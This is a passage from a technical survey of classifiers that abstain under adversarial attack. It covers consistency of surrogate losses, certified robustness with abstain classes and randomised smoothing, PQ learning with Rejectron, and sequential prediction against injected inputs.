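No continuous margin loss is calibrated on the whole unit ball for linear classifiers that abstain using a band, so none is consistent either. If every input has length 1, the double ramp with β = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 is calibrated in the running example, and consistent for distributions on which its gap is zero. A zero gap requires a single linear classifier that scores the inputs with η between 0.2 and 0.8 within 0.1 of zero, and scores the rest at least 0.5 on the correct side.

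Unrestricted functions are easier here too. The short proof for the ramp loss extends to a fixed abstention cost, though none of these papers includes this extension. For 0 < v ≤ ρ, let φ equal 1 for yα up to −ρ, decrease linearly to d at −ρ + v, stay at d up to ρ, and fall to 0 at ρ + v.

1. φ is never below the abstention loss, and the same is true of the worst cases over the ball.
2. At a score of 0 the conditional surrogate risk is d. At scores beyond ρ + v on either side it is 1 − η or η. Its minimum is therefore the smallest of η, 1 − η and d, which is also the target's.
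3. By the duality theorem, the lowest worst-case surrogate risk equals the average of this minimum on the data after an optimal attack. No abstaining classifier can have a lower target risk than that, since the attacker could always use the same attack.
4. The two lowest total risks are therefore equal, and the excess target risk is at most the excess surrogate risk.

In the running example, with v = 0.1, this loss falls from 1 to 0.2 between −0.3 and −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0 between 0.3 and 0.4. It is consistent for every distribution. Like the guarantee for the ramp, this one assumes unrestricted functions and an exact search for the worst point in each ball. The loss also has long flat stretches that make it hard to train on.

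Montreuil and colleagues prove a guarantee for learning to defer, where the system sends a declined input to an expert. The model and the experts come already trained. A separate function, the rejector, scores each destination and sends the input to the one with the highest score. An expert who always costs d would amount to abstention at a fixed cost. If the minimizability gaps are zero, their theorem bounds the excess deferral loss by

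K × (excess surrogate loss of the rejector) + (excess cost of the model).

The surrogate is a worst-case ramp inside a logarithm or a similar function. The class of rejectors must be symmetric. For every input, it must also contain a rejector that ranks the destinations in the same order throughout the ball, with the scores of any two destinations at least k apart. The attacker can alter only the rejector's input, while the model and the experts receive the clean input, so this attacker is much weaker than one who can also change the model's answer.

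For the logarithmic version, the paper gives K = ln 2, but K has to be at least 1/ln 2, about 1.44. This is because, when the model is always right and the only expert is always wrong, a rejector that firmly chooses the expert has an excess loss of 1 and an excess surrogate loss of ln 2. The paper also says that the gaps vanish for unrestricted functions, but they need not, since two neighbouring inputs may have different best destinations, just as the points at 0.05 and −0.05 have different labels.

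The remaining problem is with SARD, the method that Montreuil and colleagues train. SARD minimises a convex upper bound on the ramp-based loss, and its guarantee compares the risk under this upper bound with the lowest risk under the ramp-based loss. Even minimising the convex loss perfectly may leave a difference between the two. When the model and an expert are equally good choices for an input, the convex loss is lowest if both have the same score, and a tiny change to the input can then decide which of them handles it.

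SARD nevertheless did well in the experiments. Under routing attacks on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 17.2% for the existing system. On clean images its accuracy was 67.0%, about six percentage points lower than the existing system's. When the attacker steered images towards a deliberately weak expert, SARD's accuracy was 64.8% and the existing system's was 13.4%.

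## Certified guarantees for abstaining classifiers

While consistency concerns average losses and exact minimisation, a certificate is a proof about one trained classifier and one input. It shows that no attack within the budget makes the classifier give a wrong label. If the classifier may abstain, the proof must show that it gives the right label or abstains at every point in the ball around the input. A certificate of correct labelling is stronger because it also rules out abstention.

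In the running example, an input has a certificate of correct labelling if yα is above 0.4, and one that allows abstention if yα is at least −0.2. The second guarantee is also easier to prove. For an input with yα = 0.5, proving correct labelling requires showing that no attack moves the score by 0.2 or more, while the weaker guarantee only requires showing that no attack moves it by more than 0.8. The true limit is 0.1, so a bound eight times as large would still be enough for the weaker guarantee. This helps with neural networks, where the available bounds are often very loose.

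The weaker certificate does not prevent an attacker from forcing the classifier to abstain, and a classifier that always abstains satisfies it at every input. The certificate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

Both certificates refer to the true label, which researchers know for a test set but an operator does not know for a new input. The operator can prove only that the classifier gives no point in the ball a different label from the input's. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such a proof can also exist for an input that an attacker has already altered. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the original lies in the ball around the altered input, so the classifier gives the original the same label or abstains on it, but that label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues also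 advise keeping certificates private, because an attacker can use them to rule out places to search.

### Interval bounds with an abstain class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, give a neural network an extra output for abstention. The network computes a score for each class and for abstaining, and the highest score decides. The attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to γ. Let z_y, z_a and z_k be the scores of the true class, of abstention and of a wrong class k. The certificate requires, at every point within the attacker's reach and for every wrong class,

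max{z_y, z_a} ≥ z_k.

Checking this exactly is too slow for large networks, so the method uses interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network:

1. Each input coordinate starts with the interval from x_i − γ to x_i + γ.
2. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns the interval centres c into Wc + b and the half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
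3. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so one applies it to both ends of each interval.
4. At the last hidden layer, the intervals form a box that contains every combination of values an attacker can produce, along with some that no attacker can.
5. For each wrong class, one looks for a weight t between 0 and 1 such that (1 − t)(z_y − z_k) + t(z_a − z_k) is never negative in the box.

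The weighted sum in step 5 can't exceed the larger of the two leads, so if it is never negative, the true class or abstention always scores at least as high as class k. The sum is linear in the hidden values, so its minimum is at a corner of the box and is easy to compute.

In this example, the input is (0.5, 0.3), the label is +1 and the budget is 0.1. The network has two hidden values, h₁ = max{0, x₁ − x₂} and h₂ = max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5}. Its scores are 4h₁ for +1, h₂ for −1 and 0.8 − h₁ for abstaining. On the clean input these are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, so the network outputs +1.

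Under attack, x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.4. The interval for h₁ therefore runs from 0 to 0.4, and the one for h₂ from 0.1 to 0.5.

- The lead of +1 over −1 is 4h₁ − h₂, which can be as low as −0.5 in the box.
- The lead of abstention over −1 is 0.8 − h₁ − h₂, which can be as low as −0.1.
- With t = 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.64 − h₂, which is at least 0.14.

Neither the +1 output nor the abstain output is guaranteed to score higher than −1 on its own, but at every point the attacker can reach, one of them does, so the input has a certificate. The certificate requires the abstain output. If the attacker moves the input to (0.4, 0.4), the scores are 0 for +1, 0.3 for −1 and 0.8 for abstaining, so the network abstains. Without the abstain output, it would have answered −1.

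The true smallest lead is 0.18, not 0.14. The interval method underestimates it because it allows h₁ = 0.16 and h₂ = 0.5 together, which no input within the budget produces. The same calculation at other budgets shows how much the choice of statement matters:

| Statement about this input | Budgets for which interval bounds prove it |
|---|---|
| The network always answers +1 | Below 0.02 |
| It would always answer +1 if it had no abstain output | Below 0.05 |
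| It never answers −1 | Below 0.17 |

The extra output makes it harder to guarantee a right answer and much easier to rule out a wrong one.

### Several abstain classes

A single abstain output covers a limited region. In the space of the last hidden layer, the points where abstention beats a given class lie on one side of a flat boundary. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, therefore use several abstain outputs, any of which counts as declining. The certificate now needs a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, one for the true class and one for each abstain class. Any weights that keep the sum non-negative throughout the box are enough, so the search for them need not be exact. (The theorem as printed has an inequality reversed, but the proof in the appendix is right.)

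In their toy example, inputs lie on a line, with clean ones clustered around 0 and altered ones around 10 and −10. A third of the inputs are clean. With one abstain class, the detector is a single threshold, and they report a lowest error of about 0.34, at a threshold of 5. Flagging every input gives a slightly lower error, 1/3. With two abstain classes, the detector can flag everything beyond 5 on either side. They put its error below 0.1, and the densities they give imply about 0.005.

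Training does not always find the better arrangement. In the toy example, there is a local minimum where both thresholds are near 5 and the extra class is useless. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy and observed it on CIFAR-10. Shallow networks improved as the number of abstain classes rose from one to four, then got worse, and with ten they did worse than with one. To prevent this, they penalize any abstain class whose average weight in the certificates falls below a set minimum. With the penalty, results were about the same for any number of abstain classes from four to ten.

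One could instead merge the abstain classes into one by adding a layer that takes their maximum. This gives the same classifier, but interval bounds become looser with every layer. In a test on 400 points, the bounds failed on 13 with the original network and on 21 with an equivalent network with the extra layer.

The table gives their 2021 and 2022 results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10, converted from errors to accuracies. These results are now of historical interest. In the rows without abstention, certified accuracy means that the label is provably right throughout the ball, while in the rows with abstention it means that the classifier cannot give a wrong label anywhere in the ball.

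| Method | Clean (8/255) | Certified (8/255) | Clean (16/255) | Certified (16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no abstention | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| Tighter linear bounds, no abstention | 46.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| One abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several abstain classes, interval bounds | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

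β-CROWN is a slower and more precise verifier. When the bounds leave open whether a value entering a ReLU is positive or negative, it can treat the two cases separately. At 8/255, it accounts for 3.9 of the 6.1 percentage points by which the last row exceeds the result for one abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues give no β-CROWN result for that network, so the benefit of the additional classes is closer to two points.

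At 16/255, the certified accuracy in the last row is higher than the clean accuracy. This is possible because abstaining on a clean image counts against clean accuracy but not against certified accuracy. A certificate also covers the clean image, so the network must abstain on at least 3.4% of the clean images. At most 33.8% of the images can be both certified and classified correctly when clean.

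Because of Tramèr's equivalence, comparing rows with abstention to rows without it at half the budget is fairer than comparing both at the same budget. One abstain class gives 32.1% at 16/255, and the best network without abstention has 33.1% at 8/255.

### Abstention in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also produces certificates and sometimes abstains, but its abstentions have a different meaning. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input, and take the label that this base classifier gives most often. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no attack of Euclidean length below

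R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

With two labels, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the most vulnerable is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. Moving the input by a distance s lowers this classifier's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as s is less than R. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

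For a neural network, one has to estimate these probabilities by classifying many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' prediction method compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains unless a statistical test supports the leading label as the more likely one. The chance of returning a label other than the most likely one is at most 0.1%. With two labels and 100 copies, the leading label needs at least 67 of the copies.

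Suppose the base classifier labels 60% of an input's noisy copies +1. With 100 copies, the method abstains about nine times in ten. With 1,000 copies, 553 +1 labels are enough for an answer, so it almost always answers +1. The two cases differ only in the amount of evidence. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the abstention rate was 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attack does not have to cause abstention. If the base classifier is linear, it labels 90% of the noisy copies −1 after an attack moves this input by about 0.38. The smoothed classifier then returns −1 with a certified radius of 0.32 around the altered input.

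An attacker can also force abstention inside the certified radius by making the two labels almost equally likely. For p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the formula for the lowered probability guarantees that the method will almost always answer, but only within about 0.11 of the input with 100 copies and about 0.30 with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues mention this weakness and suggest certifying a margin between the labels instead.

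Certification similarly computes a lower confidence limit for p_A, abstains if the limit is 1/2 or less, and otherwise puts the limit into the radius formula. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is below 1, so with σ = 0.25 the radius can't exceed about 0.95. This is why certified accuracy on MNIST with σ = 0.25 is zero at radius 1 in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), even for methods with over 95% at radius 0.75.

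Recent papers still use the procedure. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies it with 10,000 copies. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, but makes the classifier always answer when it tests certain privacy attacks, since an attack could otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses noise in a rule that aims to decline attacked inputs. A single noisy copy of the input determines both the label and whether the system approves it. The guarantee limits how often, on average over inputs, an attacker can get a changed label approved. This is much weaker than a certificate for each input, because a limit of 1% would allow an attacker to succeed every time on one input in a hundred. The guarantee also covers only whether the label changes, not whether it is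 wrong.

### Recent certified accuracy

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Their accuracy on clean images was 67% and 57%, respectively. Later methods have surpassed these figures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that only methods that use diffusion models outperform its own on ImageNet, and these are 9 to 12 times slower.

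Some of the best recent results without random sampling come from networks whose scores provably change no faster than the input. The certified radius then follows from the gap between the scores. Bounds on how fast the scores can change are useless for ordinary networks, but Leino and colleagues found them several orders of magnitude smaller in networks trained for this kind of certificate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds most of each network from matrices that preserve length, which keeps the bound tight, and scales to two billion parameters.

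| Dataset | Euclidean budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1 on ImageNet, this is well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019, although smoothing's guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

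These networks always answer, but the figures also imply results for an abstaining version. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network abstains whenever its certified radius is below 36/255. As in Leino and colleagues' construction, two images with different labels must then be at least 72/255 apart. With an attack budget just under 72/255, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Always answers | Abstains at small radii |
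|---|---|---|
| Right answer on the clean image | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Provably no wrong label under attack | 68.6% | At least 81.7% |
| Provably the right answer under attack | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The last figure is lower because an image needs a radius of 108/255 to guarantee a radius of at least 36/255 after the attack. Abstention raises the share of images protected from wrong labels by 13 percentage points and lowers the share with a guaranteed right answer by about as much.

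These budgets limit the Euclidean length of the change, so they aren't comparable to the 8/255 in the experiments with abstain classes, which limits the change to each coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by up to 8/255 can produce a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, whereas 36/255 is about 0.14. At 8/255 per coordinate, networks with bounded rates of change now lead on CIFAR-10 as well, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

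Certificates that allow a warning instead of an answer are also common for patch attacks, which can change the pixels in a small area of an image arbitrarily. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 82.0% on ImageNet for a square patch covering 1% of the image. The warnings are again a drawback, because systems with certified detection often have to resort to their fallback, as noted in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), which instead certifies that the prediction stays correct under attack.

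## Guarantees against attackers without a perturbation limit

Certificates cover attacks within a fixed distance of a clean input, but many real attackers aren't bound by that limit. For example, spammers may lay a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image to get it past a detector. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the attacker submit any input.

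This changes which label counts as correct. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a fixed function f, from a known class of classifiers, gives every possible input its true label, including inputs that an attacker invents. If the original input's label still applied, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a dog, and the classifier would be wrong to answer "dog". Because f determines every label, there is no label noise and η is always 0 or 1. This removes Chow's reason for abstaining, that some inputs are hard even when η is known. The remaining reason to abstain is that the training data may not determine an input's label.

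### Why two quantities need a bound

A classifier that always answers can't guarantee any level of accuracy against this attacker. Unless it equals f everywhere, it is wrong on some input, and an attacker who finds that input can submit it repeatedly until nearly every answer is wrong. An abstention band around the decision boundary doesn't catch confident mistakes, so the classifier has to abstain wherever the training data don't determine the label, which may be far from that boundary.

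A bound on wrong answers alone would again allow a classifier that always abstains. A bound on abstentions over the attacker's inputs is out of reach, because the attacker may send only inputs about which the training data reveal nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore bound these two shares together:

- the share of test inputs, from any source, that get a wrong answer
- the share of clean inputs on which the classifier abstains.

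They call this PQ learning, where P is the distribution of clean inputs and Q is the distribution of test inputs. As in Tramèr's robust error with detection, abstaining on an attacker's input is not penalized.

### Rejectron

The guarantee depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. A class shatters a set of k inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them, some classifier in the class gives those labels. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of classifiers on a line that output +1 inside some interval and −1 outside it shatters any two points. It can't shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so V = 2.

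Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled clean inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and an error tolerance ε:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training inputs.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
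4. Otherwise stop. Answer with h on everything that is left.

The true function f is always one of the candidates in step 2, because it also agrees with h on the training inputs. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm would not stop. The algorithm therefore gives wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, even if an attacker chose them.

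The argument for clean inputs uses chance. Every round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the rejected region is built from that many classifiers at most. It contains no training input. New clean inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and a region this simple that misses all n of the old ones is unlikely to catch many of the new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, both shares are at most

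ε* = √((2V/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

if one runs the algorithm with ε = ε*. For intervals, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 7.6%, and with a million inputs it is about 0.9%.

The bound holds even if the attacker knows the training data, h and the algorithm, and sees the clean test inputs before deciding which to replace. It also covers the clean inputs that the attacker doesn't replace, so the attacker can't make the classifier abstain on many inputs from other people. The attacker can still overwhelm a human reviewer with their own inputs.

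A small example shows what the test batch contributes. Suppose the training inputs are the integers from 1 to 10, all labelled −1, h outputs −1 everywhere, and ε = 0.2. The test batch has clean inputs at 0.5, 2.4, 3.7, 5.2, 6.6 and 8.1, and four copies of 7.5 from an attacker. An interval that agrees with h on the training inputs must lie between two neighbouring training inputs or beyond them all. An interval between 7 and 8 can cover all four copies of 7.5, which make up 40% of the batch. This exceeds ε, so the algorithm abstains on that interval. Each remaining gap contains at most one test input, or 10% of the batch, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops.

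If the true interval does contain 7.5, the classifier has avoided four errors. If it lies in another gap, there is at most one error. Without the batch, the gap between 7 and 8 looks like any other, and the classifier would have to abstain in all of them or leave some open to a repeated attack. (With ten inputs only the error guarantee means anything, as the bound on clean abstentions is far above 100%.)

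### What the guarantee costs

The amount of data needed grows quickly as the desired error shrinks. When training and test inputs have the same distribution, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly as V/n. Here it falls as √(V/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general, whether training or test inputs are scarce. For V = 1,000 and an error bound of 5%, the formula requires about 20 million training inputs and 20 million test inputs. Neural networks usually have a much larger VC dimension, so the theorem gives no useful number for them.

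The learner also needs all the test inputs before it classifies any of them. This suits a platform that checks the day's images overnight, but not a self-driving car, which has to classify each image immediately. Palumbo and colleagues' theory of retraining on the test batch assumes the same access, but it also assumes a perturbation limit.

The classifier can also abstain on inputs that are new but harmless. The share of all test inputs on which it abstains is at most the clean abstention rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of inputs under the two distributions. If P and Q don't overlap, that distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on every input. The bound is better for inputs that are only more common under Q than under P. For example, abstentions on inputs at most three times as likely under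 Q as under P make up a share of all test inputs no larger than three times the clean abstention rate. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that people underrepresented in the training data may get fewer answers, and advise against using PQ learning to make up for unrepresentative data.

Their experiments with handwritten letters trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and tested it on two batches, each half clean. The other half was capitals in one batch, a harmless change, and in the other a malicious one, thousands of near-copies of one misclassified image per letter. A simplified version of their method, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, rejected mostly the capitals in the first batch and the copies in the second. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that doesn't use the test batch to decide what to reject, handled the capitals well but had a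 reported error rate of 76.8% on the batch with copies. That figure presumably refers to the adversarial half, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on clean letters. Near-copies are about the easiest attack to spot in a batch, so the test illustrates the argument but is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a more varied attack.

Label noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to 2% of training inputs and 2% of test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that wrong answers and abstentions on clean inputs both stay below 5%.

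### Faster algorithms

Step 2 of Rejectron amounts to finding the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial data set. This data set contains n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an oracle that solves this problem, but it is NP-hard even for very simple classes, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*.

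Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, use a weaker oracle. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that h labels +1 from those it labels −1. In each part, it trains classifiers to pick out test inputs while almost never picking a clean one, and it abstains on whatever they pick. To see why the separation helps, suppose the clean inputs are u and −u, the test batch adds v and −v, and the classifiers are lines through the origin. No such line has both u and −u on one side, so none can separate the clean pair from the added pair. Within the part that h labels +1, a line can separate u from v.

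Slice-and-Dice needs a reliable learner as its oracle, which first avoids false alarms and then tries to miss as little as possible. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. An efficient PQ learner for simple "and" rules would therefore also learn "or" combinations of such rules from ordinary data, a problem that Klivans and colleagues still described as open in May 2026.

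One way round this is to assume more about the clean inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) assumes they are normally distributed, or uniform over strings of ±1. Its algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose square is much larger on average over the test inputs than it should be for clean ones. Nearly all the inputs where the square is very large must then be outliers, so the algorithm abstains there and repeats the search. For linear classifiers without label noise, m input coordinates and normally distributed clean inputs, the running time is m^O(log 1/ε), where earlier methods took exponential time. With label noise the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is on the order of 10,000 at ε = 0.1, so the algorithm is impractical even though its running time is polynomial in m for fixed ε.

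Testable distribution shift (TDS) learning is a cruder option that accepts or rejects the test batch as a whole. An attacker who adds a few strange inputs may therefore make the learner reject everyone else's too. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan reduce this risk with versions that tolerate a shift of order ε.

Klivans and colleagues prove that rejecting whole batches is no easier to compute than abstaining on individual inputs when the clean distribution is arbitrary. A learner that rejects a batch has in effect distinguished training inputs from test inputs, even if only slightly better than chance for a single input. They amplify this small advantage by splitting the inputs into regions. In each region, either the whole-batch learner accepts or the inputs come almost entirely from one of the two sources, and the classifier abstains where nearly all are test inputs. Learning linear classifiers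 is therefore computationally hard in both models. However, they give an efficient algorithm for the case where the learner can query the labels of inputs of its choice before it receives the test batch.

### Attacks along random directions

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) also removes the distance limit, but for changes to an input's features, the list of numbers a neural network computes from it. The attacker may move the features any distance, but only along a line whose direction is random. A tiny change to the input can move the features a long way, and the original label still applies because the input itself barely changes.

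Any classifier that always answers loses to this attacker on at least one class:

1. Draw a ball around the origin of the feature space, so large that almost all the clean data lie close to its centre.
2. The labels divide up the ball, so some class y* gets at most half of its volume.
3. Take a clean input of class y* near the centre. A ball of the same size around this input almost coincides with the first one, so a random point in it has a label other than y* with probability close to 1/2 or more.
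4. Picking a random point in the ball means picking a random direction and then a distance. For nearly half of all directions, at least, some distance therefore gives the attacker a wrong label.

Changing the boundary to protect one class makes another easier to attack. A classifier that abstains can leave most of the space unlabelled, and step 2 then fails. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule that gives an input the label of the training example with the closest features if the distance is below a threshold τ, and abstains otherwise.

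The attacker now has to reach a ball of radius τ around a training example of another class. With τ = 0.1 and a single such example at distance 1, about 6.4% of lines pass through the ball in two dimensions, 0.5% in three dimensions, and fewer than one in a billion in ten dimensions. In general, with m training examples, k feature dimensions and all examples of other classes at least r away, the probability of a wrong label is at most about m·(cτ/r)^(k−1) for some constant c. A smaller τ lowers this probability but makes the classifier abstain on more clean inputs. Such abstentions stay rare if the clean data form dense clusters that the training examples cover.

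On CIFAR-10, with 512 features, the attacker always fooled an ordinary linear classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule with τ = 2 still had a robust error of 33.4% on features trained with labels, because some examples of different classes lay close together. Deleting training examples within a distance of 2 of an example from another class cut this error to 4.8%, and the classifier abstained on 3.3% of clean images. On features trained without labels, the same deletion reduced the error to 3.1%, but the classifier abstained on half of the clean images.

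An abstention band around a linear boundary would not have helped, since the attacker can move past it. The model's weakness is its assumption that the attack direction is random. An attacker who knows the network can search for input changes that push the features towards another class. Balcan and colleagues allow directions that are not quite uniformly distributed, with an error bound that grows in proportion to how concentrated the distribution is, but their theorem does not cover a freely chosen direction.

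### One input at a time

Rejectron has a clean training set and sees the test batch in advance. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that has neither advantage. In each of T rounds, the attacker injects an input of their choice or lets the learner receive one drawn from the clean distribution. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, even if the input was injected. Wrong answers are penalized in every round, but abstentions are penalized only in clean rounds, those without an injected input. The learner is never told which rounds were clean.

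Prompt labels like these are unusual but do occur. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. Waiting reveals the correct branch, and a wrong guess wastes the early work.

A threshold classifier on a line answers +1 above some threshold and −1 below it. If the learner always has to answer, the attacker can keep injecting inputs in the gap between the highest known −1 and the lowest known +1, and can force a mistake every time. A learner that abstains in the gap is never wrong, and it rarely abstains on clean inputs. Of the first n clean inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the threshold would have fallen in the gap had it come last, so the chance that the nth does is at most 2/n. Over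 a million rounds, this adds up to at most 29 expected clean abstentions, however many inputs the attacker injects, because injected inputs can only narrow the gap.

The same caution fails for intervals. A learner that has seen only −1s can't rule out a small interval between any two of them, so it would abstain on every new input. It has to risk some wrong answers and make sure it learns a lot from each mistake.

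Goel and colleagues do this for a learner that knows the clean distribution, with at most about V²·ln T expected mistakes and 6V expected clean abstentions. They conjectured that V² could be V, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it in November 2026. Let p_k be the probability that the classifiers not yet ruled out shatter k fresh clean inputs. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

U = 1 + B·p₁ + B²·p₂ + … + B^V·p_V,

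where B is a number it chooses. For each new input it works out what U would become if the label were +1 and if it were −1. It abstains if both values are above ¾U, and otherwise gives the label with the larger value. A mistake then leaves the smaller one, so U shrinks by at least a quarter. Since U starts at no more than (1 + B)^V and never falls below 1, there are at most V·ln(1 + B)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The chance of abstaining in a clean round is at most 2/B, so B = T gives at most two expected clean abstentions in total.

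With thresholds and clean inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, p₁ is the width g of the gap and U = 1 + Tg. An input in the gap splits it in two, and the two possible values of U add up to 2 + Tg. If g is at least 1/T, these values can't both exceed ¾(1 + Tg), so the learner always answers. When the gap is narrower, the learner may abstain, but a clean input lands there with probability less than 1/T. In a million rounds, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes, and the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is less than one.

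For small classes, the new bound on mistakes is no better than the older one. With a million rounds, it allows 96 mistakes at V = 2, compared with about 55 under the older bound, and it is lower only when V is at least 4. Both methods also require a lot of computation. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the number of samples needed to estimate the probabilities directly grows as T to a power proportional to V.

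### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that does not know the clean distribution can't estimate it from past inputs, because the attacker may have injected most of them. For classes with V = 1, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues still keeps mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs to about √(T·ln T) each, up to a small constant. Edelman and Goel prove that √T is unavoidable for some of these classes, though not for thresholds.

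The attacker uses a tree in which every node has about √T branches. The true function labels the nodes on one hidden path from the root +1 and all other nodes −1. The rounds are divided into about √T blocks, and each block shows random children of the next node on the path. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the attacker fills the others with indistinguishable inputs. An abstention therefore has about a 1/√T chance of counting against the learner. Until the +1 child of a block has appeared, an answer has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T rounds, the learner loses about √T whether it abstains or answers.

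Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension V. Against an oblivious attacker, who fixes all the injected inputs in advance, their learner makes a total of about T^(3/4) mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues lowered the total to √(VT) and proved that this is the best possible up to a constant. A learner can also trade one kind of error for the other, with about T^a mistakes and V·T^(1−a) abstentions on clean inputs for any 0 ≤ a < 1.

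Adaptive attackers, who respond to what the learner does, are harder to handle. For linear classifiers in the plane, Edelman and Goel's bound is about T^(2/3) over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues' bound holds for any number of coordinates p and is better for very large T, but it includes a term of order p⁵·(ln T)⁵. With two coordinates and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million before any constant factor, which is more than the number of rounds. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a useful guarantee against such attackers, and the later bounds also need extra structure.

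Nearly all of this work assumes labels without noise. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, handles random label noise, but only for thresholds and only when the clean distribution is known. It also corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions.

The table compares the main guarantees, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

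| Method | What the attacker can do | What the learner has | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | Replace any test inputs, knowing the training data and the algorithm | n labelled clean inputs, the whole test batch, an optimisation oracle | Wrong answers and clean abstentions each a share of about √(V/n) |
| Slice-and-Dice | Choose any test distribution | Labelled clean inputs, unlabelled test inputs, a reliable learner | Both shares at most ε |
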